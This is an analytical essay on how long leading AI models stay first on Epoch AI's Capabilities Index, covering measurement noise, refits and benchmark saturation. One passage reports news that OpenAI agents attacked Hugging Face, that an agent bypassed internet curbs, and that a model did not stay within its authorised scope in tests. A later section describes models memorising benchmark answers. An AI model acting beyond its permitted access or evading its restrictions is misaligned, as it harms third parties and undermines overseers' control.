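The figure for o3 is the least certain. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, has the same score as o3 to two decimal places. If Grok 4 was slightly better, a rival caught up with o3 after 84 days instead of 216, though the median would still be 72 days.

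A company can also end its own lead without training a new generation of models. OpenAI's Pro versions use more computing power per answer and cost more. Because OpenAI sells them under separate names, the index counts them as new models, and they can take the lead, as GPT-5 Pro did two months after GPT-5. If OpenAI had offered the same capability as a higher setting of the existing model, the index would have counted it as part of that model, because Epoch uses only each model's best result across its settings.

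### Do large steps bring long leads?

After GPT-4, o1-mini and o1 made the two largest steps and held the two longest leads. GPT-4 probably fits this pattern too. Its step is unknown, but a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI released three months after GPT-4 scored only 112.6, so GPT-4 was probably more than ten points better than OpenAI's previous models.

For the 15 completed leads after GPT-4's, the correlation between a leader's step and the length of its lead is about 0.65. Without o1-mini and o1, it is about −0.2. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise and fall exactly together, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means one rises exactly as the other falls.

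The whole relation between step size and length of lead comes from two models. The same company released both, three months apart, using the same new method, so they are closer to one case than two. Among the other 13, Gemini 3 Pro had the largest step (3.0 points) and one of the shortest leads (23 days), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet led for 84 days after a step of 1.2 points.

The correlation of −0.2 doesn't show that larger steps shorten leads, either. With 13 cases, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.4, so the data are compatible with a strong negative relation, a moderate positive one or none. Even this interval is too narrow, because it assumes that the cases are independent, but each lead starts where the previous one ends, and one company's release schedule affects several in a row.

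The step measures a leader's distance from the previous leader, which may come from the same company, whereas the formula uses the distance from the best rival. A fairer test compares each leader's head start at release with the number of days until a rival outscored it. Over the same 15 models, that correlation is weak, at about 0.2.

| Leader | Head start | Expected at 15 points a year | Days until a rival outscored it |
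|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 7.6 points | 184 days | 98 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 3.4 points | 82 days | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 points | 72 days | 23 |
| o3 | 2.2 points | 53 days | 216 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2 points | 30 days | 84 |

How long a lead lasts probably depends on when a rival's next major release comes, because a single release can gain more points than the leader's head start. Most leaders since o1 have started only one to three points ahead. Google gained seven points between the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro (146.2) and Gemini 3 Pro in November (153.4), and Anthropic gained six between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out 73 days apart. Gemini 3 Pro overtook o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro on the same day, even though the four had started with different head starts.

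The formula therefore helps explain why GPT-4 led for so much longer than its successors, but it can't predict whether a leader with a normal head start will stay first for three weeks or three months. That would require knowing the companies' release calendars.

### Models that companies hold back

Release schedules depend partly on how cautious developers are. OpenAI says it finished the initial training of GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent months on testing and safety work before releasing it in March 2023. If it had released the model as soon as that training ended, and rivals had kept to their schedules, GPT-4 would have led for about 18 months. Rivals might have reacted sooner, and the August version was unfinished, but OpenAI's technical advantage probably began well before GPT-4's 352-day lead.

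A company that delays releasing a model shortens its own visible lead if it is ahead, and lengthens the leader's if it is behind. The second may have happened in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. No Anthropic model took first place until Claude Fable 5 in June. If Mythos Preview was better than OpenAI's best public model, Anthropic's restrictions kept OpenAI in first place for up to two extra months, but this is a guess because Mythos Preview has no index score.

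OpenAI's safety problems in the summer of 2026 may have lengthened Claude Fable 5's lead. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Fable 5 was in first place at the time and stayed there until early September. It is unclear whether the pause delayed GPT-6 Astra, but if it did so by two weeks, Fable 5 would have led for about 72 days without the pause, instead of 84 or 86.

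*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that OpenAI had begun a broader pause in late September, which also covered evaluations and tool use by its most capable models. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) then reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

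If GPT-6 Astra still leads the index, OpenAI's decision to shelve its successor removes the most obvious candidate to replace it, so its lead will probably last longer. If another company's model has already overtaken it, as Globaia's figure of 174 may indicate, that model's lead will probably last longer instead. In both cases, a longer lead would partly reflect OpenAI's decision to wait rather than how hard the leading model is to beat.

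### How long followers take to catch up

Very few companies trade first place, so the length of their leads doesn't show how quickly other developers catch up. Another measure is how long a whole group of developers takes to reach a level that the best models have already reached. This lag is less sensitive to how often the leader replaces its own models.

Around the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that US developers had made every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models, which include many of the best open-weight models, trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

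In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months, or about seven index points. Its 2026 update, which covers the period since January 2026, gives four months and eight points. The increase is small, and the point gaps come from different editions of the index. Epoch AI compared the seven points to the gap between o3 and GPT-5, but those models are only three points apart on the mid-2026 scores.

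The update's four-month lag and eight-point gap also don't fit together well. At 14 points a year, the highest score takes about seven months to rise by eight points. Epoch AI compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. An average lag may not match an average gap when scores rise in jumps, and the lag depends heavily on which earlier model one counts from. When DeepSeek released R1, it outscored o1-mini, which was 130 days old, but not o1, which was 34 days old. So R1 was about four months behind if one counts from o1-mini, but only one month behind if one counts from o1.

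A simpler count avoids this ambiguity. It takes a fixed target, such as GPT-4's score, and measures the days until the first model from each group exceeded it:

| Target | First rival company | First Chinese model | First open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 352 days | 555 days | 497 days |
| o1 | 98 days | 220 days | 220 days |
| GPT-5 | 103 days | 243 days | 256 days |

(The dates and scores come from the data published with the leads study. Models without scores might shorten some of these times.)

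All three groups took much longer to outscore GPT-4 than to outscore o1 or GPT-5. For Chinese developers the time fell from about 18 months to seven or eight. This suggests that Anthropic's release date doesn't fully explain GPT-4's long lead, since developers that had no part in ending the lead were also slow to match GPT-4.

But the speed-up happened between GPT-4 and o1, and there is no sign that it has continued. All three groups took slightly longer to outscore GPT-5 than to outscore o1. This fits better with GPT-4 being an unusual case than with competition getting steadily fiercer, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

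The table also shows that a lead can be short even when most developers are far behind. Another company outscored GPT-5 after about three and a half months, but the Chinese and open-weight models took eight months or more. The gap can also vary by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from October 2026, puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind closed models on a separate index of cyber capabilities.

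## When a change of leader is within the margin of error

In the counts so far, a lead ends as soon as another model scores higher, even by a few hundredths of a point. The counts rank models by point estimates, the published scores without their margins of error, so ties almost never occur. But the margins are often wider than the gaps between successive leaders, so some new leaders may have been no more capable than the models they replaced.

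### How noise produces handovers

Suppose model A is half a point more capable than model B. Each model's published score is its true capability plus a random error, and the errors have a standard error of 2 points, so about two thirds of scores fall within 2 points of the truth. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or 2.83 points. B gets the higher score whenever the errors favour it by more than half a point, which happens with probability

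$$P(\text{wrong order}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{0.5}{2.83}\right) \approx 43\%$$

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The ranking is therefore only a little more reliable than a coin toss. With a true gap of 2 points, about the median step among the leaders after o1, the ranking is still wrong 24% of the time. The risk of a wrong ranking falls to 5% when the true gap reaches about 4.7 points.

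A standard error of 2 is realistic for recent leaders. In the scores that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, the 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5 and from 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval is 3.29 standard errors wide, which implies standard errors of about 2.0 and 1.8.

Noise would produce changes of leader even if progress stopped. If companies released ten equally capable models one after another, the first would lead by default. The second would have a one-in-two chance of outscoring it, the third would have a one-in-three chance of outscoring both, and so on, because each model released so far is equally likely to have had the most favorable error. The expected number of leaders is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9, so the index would show about two changes of leader on average.

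Noise can also make a lead last longer than it should. The tenth model in this example has only a 10% chance of taking first place, because it must beat the highest of nine earlier scores. Similarly, a model with a lucky score can stay first after a better model has come out.

A leader's score tends to be too high, even if the scores of all models are right on average. Among five equally capable models with standard errors of 2 points, the highest score is on average 2.3 points above their true capability, and among ten it is 3.1 points above. A company that releases one generation in several versions gets several chances at a lucky score.

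The ECI data show no clear sign of this bias, but they allow only a weak test. If leaders owed their places to luck, their scores should tend to fall as more results are added. Between the July and September editions, seven leaders' scores fell and nine rose, excluding Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose scores are fixed. But two months may not have added many results for older models, and a refit still includes the lucky results.

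### How sure it is that Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4

Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by about one point. In Epoch AI's July data, Claude 3 Opus scored 126.9 (interval 124.5 to 131.9) and GPT-4 scored 125.8 (interval 121.4 to 133.4), so GPT-4's interval contains all of Claude 3 Opus's. By September the gap had shrunk to 0.3 points.

If we treat the errors as independent and bell-shaped, the probability that Claude 3 Opus was really the better model is about 60% on the July scores and 54% on the September ones. The same calculation works for the models before and after it:

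| Model | Released | Points above GPT-4 (September) | Probability that it was better than GPT-4 | GPT-4's lead if it ended here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (first version) | 6 November 2023 | −0.2 | 48% | 237 days |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 0.3 | 54% | 352 days |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 9 April 2024 | 1.4 | 66% | 392 days |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 2.6 | 78% | 426 days |
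| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 3.8 | 95% | 464 days |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 10.5 | over 99% | 548 days |

(The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes directly from GPT-4's interval, because Sonnet's own score is fixed at 130.)

It is unclear from the scores which of these models first surpassed GPT-4. The first version of GPT-4 Turbo is nearly as likely to have done so as Claude 3 Opus. The first model that is at least 90% likely to have surpassed GPT-4 is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 464 days after it.

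Close changes of leader are common on the rest of the list too. In 12 of the 17 changes from GPT-4 to Fable 5, the old leader's September score lies inside the new leader's interval. Where the new leader's score is fixed, the count uses the old leader's interval instead. The five exceptions are the changes to o1-mini, o1, o3, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro.

### Requiring intervals that don't overlap

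One way to exclude doubtful handovers is to recognise a new leader only if its whole interval lies above the old leader's. On the July scores, this rule leaves three completed leads: GPT-4 led for 548 days until o1-mini; o1-mini for 194 days until Gemini 2.5 Pro; and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 261 days until GPT-5.2 Pro. No model had displaced GPT-5.2 Pro by June 2026, even though GPT-5.5 Pro scored almost seven points higher.

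The September intervals give a different list. Many are much narrower. GPT-5.5 Pro's, for example, had shrunk from 11.9 points to 5.9.

| Leader | Days in first place | Replaced by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 548 | o1-mini |
| o1-mini | 96 | o1 |
| o1 | 120 | o3 |
| o3 | 113 | GPT-5 |
| GPT-5 | 103 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 107 | GPT-5.4 Pro |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | at least 180 | no model by 1 September 2026 |

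(This list treats the fixed scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 as exact.)

GPT-4 has by far the longest lead in both the July and September editions, but the later leads change greatly between the two. The length of o1-mini's lead halves, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead falls from 261 days to none. Even GPT-4's 548-day lead depends on a difference of 0.06 points. In the September data, the upper end of its interval is 130.06, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130.00, does not take first place.

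The July version of this test reduces 16 completed leads to three and raises the shortest from 22 days to 194. Epoch AI expects a significance rule to have a smaller effect, lengthening several leads only "moderately". That expectation fits a less demanding test better, and there are two good reasons to prefer such a test.

Requiring two models' 90% intervals to separate before declaring a new leader is a stricter test than the 90% label suggests. If the models' errors are equal and independent, the intervals separate only when the scores are 3.29 standard errors apart, which limits the risk of wrongly declaring a new leader to about 1%. A direct test of the difference with a 5% risk requires a gap of only 2.33 standard errors. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the required gap is 6.6 points for separate intervals and 4.7 for the direct test.

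Errors are also partly shared. All the models' positions depend on the same estimates of how hard the benchmarks are. If the fit makes FrontierMath seem easier than it is, every model with a result on FrontierMath gets too low a score. That widens each model's interval but has much less effect on the order of the models. With ρ for the correlation between two models' errors, the standard error of the difference is

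$$s_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\rho s_1 s_2}$$

The more the errors have in common, the smaller this becomes. For standard errors of 2 points, the probability of ranking two models in the wrong order is:

| True gap | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 43% | 40% | 29% |
| 1 point | 36% | 31% | 13% |
| 2 points | 24% | 16% | 1% |
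| 3 points | 14% | 7% | below 0.1% |

A half-point gap is doubtful even if the two models' errors are almost identical. A two-point gap may be weak or very strong evidence that the new leader is better, depending on how similar the errors are. This matters because the gap was one to three points in so many changes of leader.

The July intervals suggest that the top models' scores share a good deal of error. GPT-5.5 Pro's interval extends 9.0 points above its score but only 2.9 below it. Fable 5's extends 8.2 above and 2.8 below, and Claude Opus 4.8's 7.6 above and 3.7 below. All three are probably lopsided because few benchmarks are still hard enough to put an upper limit on estimates of the best models' capability. If GPT-5.5 Pro's true capability were 168, Fable 5's would probably be well above 161 too. But the published tables don't include the correlations between the models' errors,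 so outsiders can't use them to test properly whether one model leads another.

### How refits changed the leader in 2026

Epoch's regular refits show how easily small errors can change the leader. Epoch AI points out that a refit can move a model's score even if nobody has tested that model again. In the earlier example with models A, B and C, C scored 27% on the benchmark Hard, which put its capability at 140, five points below the benchmark's difficulty of 145. If results from new models raised the estimated difficulty to 146 and left the slope unchanged, C's capability would rise to 141. Other models would move by different amounts, depending on which benchmarks they had been tested on.

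According to Epoch AI, such shifts are rarely large enough to reshuffle the rankings significantly. That can be true of the list as a whole and still not hold for first place, which changes hands whenever two close scores cross. In summer 2026 this happened twice without a new release:

| Edition | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 160 | 161 | Fable 5 |
| July 2026 | 161.29 | 161.00 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
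| 1 September 2026 | 161.71 | 162.48 | Fable 5 |

The June figures are from ProPakistani. In the first reversal, GPT-5.5 Pro gained about a point while Fable 5 hardly moved. In the second, Fable 5 gained about one and a half points and GPT-5.5 Pro less than half a point. GPT-5.5 Pro's score had already risen before Fable 5 came out. An earlier edition that Epoch AI used to compare open and closed models gave it 159.35.

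The evidence changed less than the ranking did. If the errors are independent, the probability that Fable 5 was the better model rose from about 48% on the July scores to about 61% on the September scores. The September scores deserve more weight because their intervals are narrower, but they still leave about a 39% chance that GPT-5.5 Pro was better.

The effect on the list of leads is large. If Fable 5 didn't take first place on 9 June, the next candidates were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. In September they scored 0.65 and 0.12 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, so neither ended its lead, but both could easily have done so:

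| If the first better model was | Released | GPT-5.5 Pro's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 47 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 92 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 131 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 133 days |

GPT-5.5 Pro's lead could therefore be anything from slightly shorter than the median to the second longest since March 2023. The last two cases would also contradict the claim that no later model stayed first for 100 days.

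Refits also change the measured time rivals take to catch up. In July, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.8 points above GPT-5.2 Pro, but in September Epoch AI placed it 0.1 points below. Epoch AI's undated page *Claude Opus 4.6* also ranks the model second at its release, with a score of 156, behind an OpenAI model from 11 December 2025 that scores 157 and is probably GPT-5.2 Pro. Under the July scores, a rival took 56 days to beat GPT-5.2 Pro. Under the September scores, it took 126 days, because the first rival to beat it was Claude Opus 4.7.

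In the same refit, two other Anthropic models dropped below the leaders they had beaten, Opus 4.7 just below GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.8 below GPT-5.4 Pro. This increased the time rivals took to beat GPT-5.3 Codex from 70 days to 112, and GPT-5.4 Pro from 84 days to 96. Across the same 15 leaders, the median time until a rival caught up rises from 72 days to 96. No model's score moved by as much as one point in these three comparisons, so the median of 72 days is less reliable than it looks.

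Later refits have moved scores further. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* gives that model 160, after earlier scores of 158.3 in July and 157.7 in September. The page also gives 163 to an OpenAI model released on the same day as GPT-5.5 Pro. Because refits change the scores, those from different editions are not safe to compare.

GPT-6 Astra may already have lost first place. Two Epoch model pages show a best score of 173, close to the 174 on Globaia's website and six points above the 167 that Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra in September. A refit of the index could account for part of that increase, since models with scores in both editions rose by about one or two points. A newer leader seems the more likely explanation for the rest, but the pages don't name the model with the highest score.

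### Other ways to report first place

The simplest alternative is to let models share first place. On the September scores, Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are within 1.5 points of one another, so one could call them joint leaders. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported such a tie on its own index in September, between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

Ties don't always produce a clear group. If a gap of up to 2.5 points counts as a tie, GPT-5.6 Sol ties with Fable 5, and its smaller version GPT-5.6 Terra ties with Sol, but Terra is 3.6 points behind Fable 5. The usual solution is to compare every model only with the highest scorer, which again makes the group depend on whichever model got the luckiest score.

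Another option is to report each model's probability of being the best. If we consider only the four leading models of September and treat their errors as independent, the results are:

| Model | Score | Probability of being first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 13% |

Fable 5 is the most likely leader, but one of the other three models is probably better. The company comparison is a little clearer, with a 63% chance that Anthropic leads and a 37% chance that OpenAI does. Adding up a model's probability of leading on each day would give its expected time in first place. Two nearly equal models would split the days between them, and small score changes from a refit would alter the split only slightly.

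Epoch AI appears to have what it needs to estimate each model's probability of being first. It calculated the uncertainty of its September trend using 500 bootstrap samples, which are alternative sets of scores that reflect the uncertainty in the data. The share of samples in which a model comes first would estimate this probability and take shared errors into account. Like the published intervals, the estimate would still miss the effects of tuning to popular benchmarks.

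A minimum margin is easier to explain. It recognises a new leader only if it beats the current one by a set number of points. The September scores give these results for leads that ended by 23 April 2026:

| Minimum margin | GPT-4's lead | Longest later lead | Median later lead | Number of later leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 352 days | 98 days | 49 days | 15 |
| 1 point | 392 days | 113 days | 52.5 days | 12 |
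| 2 points | 426 days | 122 days | 99.5 days | 8 |
| 3 points | 464 days | 174 days | 84 days | 7 |

Requiring a new leader to be ahead by one point barely changes the median time in first place, which fits Epoch's word "moderately", but requiring two points doubles it. The right margin depends on how strongly the errors in the two models' scores are correlated. If each score has a standard error of 2 points and the accepted risk of a false handover is 5%, the margin would be 4.7 points with independent errors but only 1.5 points with a correlation of 0.9.

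Any fixed margin creates new close calls. With a two-point margin, Gemini 2.5 Pro misses first place by 0.04 points and GPT-5.2 Pro takes it by 0.01. It is therefore better to publish results for several margins than for just one.

GPT-4's lead is exceptionally long in every case, between 2.7 and 3.6 times as long as the next longest in the table. With any of the three margins, Fable 5 no longer displaces GPT-5.5 Pro, whose lead then lasts at least 131 days, but GPT-4's is still at least 2.7 times as long as any other. The typical length of a later lead is much less certain. It can be seven weeks or fourteen, depending on how large a gain counts as a change of leader.

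## What benchmark saturation does to a lead

A benchmark can separate two models only if it has questions that one is more likely to get right than the other. As the best models approach full marks, such questions run out. This can lengthen or shorten a lead, depending on whether the ranking uses one benchmark or many.

### How a benchmark runs out of information

The benchmark Hard from the earlier example has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2. The two models in each row below are five index points apart, but the difference between their expected scores on Hard shrinks down the table from 24 percentage points to about one.

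| Capabilities | Expected scores on Hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 142.5 and 147.5 | 38% and 62% | 24 points |
| 150 and 155 | 73% and 88% | 15 points |
| 160 and 165 | 95.3% and 98.2% | 2.9 points |
| 165 and 170 | 98.2% and 99.3% | 1.1 points |

If Hard had 100 questions, the last two models would differ by about one right answer. Chance typically shifts the score of a model with a true success rate of 98% by about 1.4 percentage points, so the weaker model would often match or beat the stronger one.

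Epoch AI assumes that results scatter around the expected score *p* with a standard deviation of 2σ√(p(1−p)), where σ is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. One more index point of capability raises the expected score by αp(1−p), where α is the slope. Dividing the rise by the scatter and squaring the result gives the information that one benchmark result contains about a model's capability:

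$$I \approx \frac{[\alpha\,p(1-p)]^2}{4\sigma^2\,p(1-p)} = \frac{\alpha^2\,p(1-p)}{4\sigma^2}$$

(The formula is approximate because Epoch's fit uses a beta distribution, which becomes lopsided near 0% and 100%.)

When a model's expected score p on a benchmark is 50%, p(1−p) is 0.25. At 98% it is 0.0196, about one thirteenth as much, so it would take 13 benchmarks at 98% to give as much information about the model's capability as one at 50% with the same slope and noise. The standard error of the capability estimate is 1/√I, where I is the information. With a slope of 0.2 and noise σ of 0.1, the standard error grows from 2 index points at 50% to about 7 at 98%.

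The formula squares the slope, so steep benchmarks are very informative until models saturate them. ARC-AGI is steeper than WeirdML, and if the two are equally noisy, it gives about seven times as much information about a model at 145.4, the difficulty they share. For a model at 165, WeirdML gives about 30% more information, because the model should score 98% on ARC-AGI but only 83% on WeirdML.

The essay *a benchmark is a sensor* applies a simpler version of this calculation to FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It finds that a score of 50% determines a model's index score to within 0.75 points, and a score of 95% to within 4 points. This version assumes equal noise at every score, although the essay acknowledges that results vary less near 0% and 100%. With Epoch's noise formula, the margin at 95% would be about 1.7 points.

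### Longer leads on one test, shorter leads on an index

A leader near the maximum score on a single benchmark can be almost impossible to overtake, and if it answers every valid question correctly, later models can at best tie with it. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. According to *BYOB*, the best models' scores then levelled off, although the same models made double-digit gains on other benchmarks. A ranking based on MMLU alone would therefore have made GPT-4 look harder to beat than it was.

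An index also includes unsaturated benchmarks, but fewer and fewer of them help to rank the best models. If the index averages percentages, the top scores bunch together. The ECI's fit undoes this by treating a one-point difference near the top of Hard as five index points. But it magnifies random differences too, so the margin of error grows.

Suppose a leader is one point more capable than each of the next five models its rivals release. If every score has an independent standard error of 0.5 points, there is a 24% chance that at least one of the five outscores the leader. With a standard error of 2 points, the chance is 71%, so the leader will probably lose first place even though it is still the best model.

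Noise can lengthen a lead by hiding a real improvement, or shorten it by ranking a model first that isn't better than the leader. On the ECI, noise probably shortens leads overall, because most releases fall short of the leader and there are many chances for noise to wrongly put one first. Of the 168 models in Epoch's July data, fewer than 20 ever ranked first.

Extreme saturation could lengthen a lead even on the ECI, because a model needs at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90% to get an ECI score. A new model that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark would get no ECI score, so it couldn't take first place.

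### Adding harder benchmarks

A harder test widens the gap between the models' scores again. The models at 165 and 170 score 98.2% and 99.3% on Hard, but they should score 50% and 73% on a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 165.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index "saturation-proof" for this reason, but that depends on a continuing supply of new tests. The index started with nearly 40 benchmarks and had 59 by September 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for building meaningful tests at the frontier.

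The choice of new tests can decide which model comes first. Epoch AI describes a model whose mathematics results fit a score of 160 on the index, but whose weaker results elsewhere lower its overall score to 155. If the next hard benchmarks were all in mathematics, its overall score would move towards 160. That five-point difference is larger than any step between o1 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

The timing of new benchmarks also matters. If hard programming tests arrived a few months after the mathematics tests, the same model could gain first place and then lose it without changing. Because Epoch refits past scores, a new benchmark can also change who led in earlier months, provided the older models have results on it. When Epoch launched the index, it planned to let users choose their own subset of benchmarks, which would let them check directly whether a lead depends on the selection.

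### How quickly FrontierMath Tier 4 ran out

FrontierMath Tier 4 went from almost unsolved to saturated in 14 months. QbitAI, a Chinese technology news outlet, reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best model scored about 5% when the benchmark launched in July 2025. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-5.5, released in April, scored about 75%, and Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 88%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the benchmark saturated after the model solved the last problem that no AI had solved before.

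The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. The original had 50 problems, and Epoch AI puts its error rate at 40%. The corrected version, from June 2026, has 43 problems. Adjusting the launch score for the errors raises it from 5% to only about 8%, so the correction accounts for little of the rise.

The benchmark's steep slope helps explain the speed. The scores of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 differ by about 0.9 in log-odds, and they were 2.4 points apart on the July index, which implies a slope of about 0.38 per point, nearly twice ARC-AGI's. At that slope, Claude Opus 4.5, nine points below GPT-5.5, should score about 9%, which fits its actual result.

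A rise from 5% to 97.6% would then take about 18 index points, or 15 months at 14 points a year. The slope is a rough estimate because it comes from only two models, but the result is close to the actual 14 months. Steady AI progress can therefore saturate a benchmark as steep as Tier 4 in little more than a year, without a sudden acceleration.

GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% leaves about one of the 43 problems unsolved. A later model can beat that score by one problem at most, even if it is far more capable.

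### Signs of saturation in the index

If the top models are running out of tests hard enough to put an upper limit on their capability, their upper margins of error should grow from leader to leader while their lower margins stay about the same. The intervals that Epoch AI published in July 2026 fit this prediction:

| Leader | Score | Margin below | Margin above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 126.9 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
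| o1 | 142.7 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.4 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.9 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 2.9 | 9.0 |

Another possible cause of new models' wide margins is that few testers have evaluated them yet. Sparse data can certainly widen margins. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has an upper margin of 15.6 points, compared with 6.1 for Claude Opus 4.1, which has almost the same score. GPT-4, from a period with few results, has wide margins on both sides, 4.4 points below and 7.6 above.

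We can separate the two causes by comparing models of similar capability but different age. Among the 11 models with July scores between 149 and 152, the five from 2025 have an average upper margin of 6.6 points, and the six from 2026 average 6.7. Kimi K2.7 Code, released in June 2026, has the same upper margin as GPT-5, which is ten months older. The margins therefore seem to grow with capability rather than newness, as we would expect if saturation were the cause.

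But much of the upper margin may come from uncertainty about the scale. In July, Epoch gave GPT-5's score an interval of 147.3 to 156.3. By September, it was treating that score, which helps set the scale, as exact, and GPT-5.5 Pro's upper margin had fallen from 9.0 points to 3.2, while its lower margin had barely changed. Harder benchmarks may also have contributed to the drop, but the two sets of scores don't show how much. The July margins are therefore weaker evidence of saturation than they appear, and they probably overstate the doubt about which model was best.

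The steps between leaders show no sign of saturation, which would make them smaller by squeezing the top scores together. From GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro they were 0.5, 3.0, 1.3, 1.1, 2.1 and 3.4 points. They averaged 1.9, about the same as the 1.8 average for the previous four steps, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5. This isn't a strong test, because the ECI's fit is designed to prevent such squeezing, but it suggests that the fit has worked so far. In October 2026 Epoch AI described the index's upward trend as continuing "unabated".

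Leads haven't become steadily shorter. GPT-5.3 Codex led for 28 days in early 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro for 49 and, based on the September scores, Fable 5 for at least 84.

Saturation also can't explain why leads fell from 352 days to about 40 in the spring of 2024. The index now includes many tests that were far too hard for models from that time, so those models scored far below its upper limit. If saturation has shortened any leads on today's index, they are the most recent ones.

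### Faulty questions

A benchmark can saturate well below 100% if some of its questions are faulty. In September 2026 Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, an auditing project that rates benchmarks as verified, flawed, or lacking enough information to judge.

SWE-bench Verified, which is part of the ECI, is one of the benchmarks rated flawed. In each of its 500 problems, a model has to fix a fault in the code of a real software project, and automated tests check the result. Its developers had 93 programmers check the problems, with three reviewing each one. Even so, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty.

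That estimate was probably too low. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would therefore score at most 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so the leading model may have been much closer to the limit than its score suggested.

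Epoch's correction for known errors turns a raw score of 54% on the original FrontierMath Tier 4 into 90%, but such a correction is only as accurate as the estimated error rate. If a test has an error rate of 16% and the index assumes 7.5%, it will correct a raw score of 80.9% to 87% instead of 96%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, this underestimate would lower the model's estimated capability by more than six points.

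Faults in a benchmark can change the order of models as well as their scores if they affect some models more than others. For example, a faulty test may accept one model's way of solving a problem and reject another's. Stanford HAI's *Squashing "Fantastic Bugs": Researchers Look to Fix Flaws in AI Benchmarks* warns that such flaws can promote weaker models and penalise better ones. These flaws matter more near saturation, when a few disputed questions may be all that separates the leaders.

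### Training for the test

A developer can also gain first place by improving a model's test scores more than the skills the tests are meant to measure. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies and lists gaming of results and data contamination among the common problems. Contamination means test questions or answers have ended up in a model's training data, by accident or on purpose.

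OpenAI found contamination on SWE-bench Verified. *BYOB* recounts that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce original fixes from memory when given only a task's identifier and a short hint. This memory is especially useful because the faulty tests accept the original fix but may reject a correct solution that a model works out itself.

Developers can also tune the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold alone shifts results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Customising the scaffold for each model shows each model's best performance, but it risks fitting the scaffold to the test and makes comparisons less fair.

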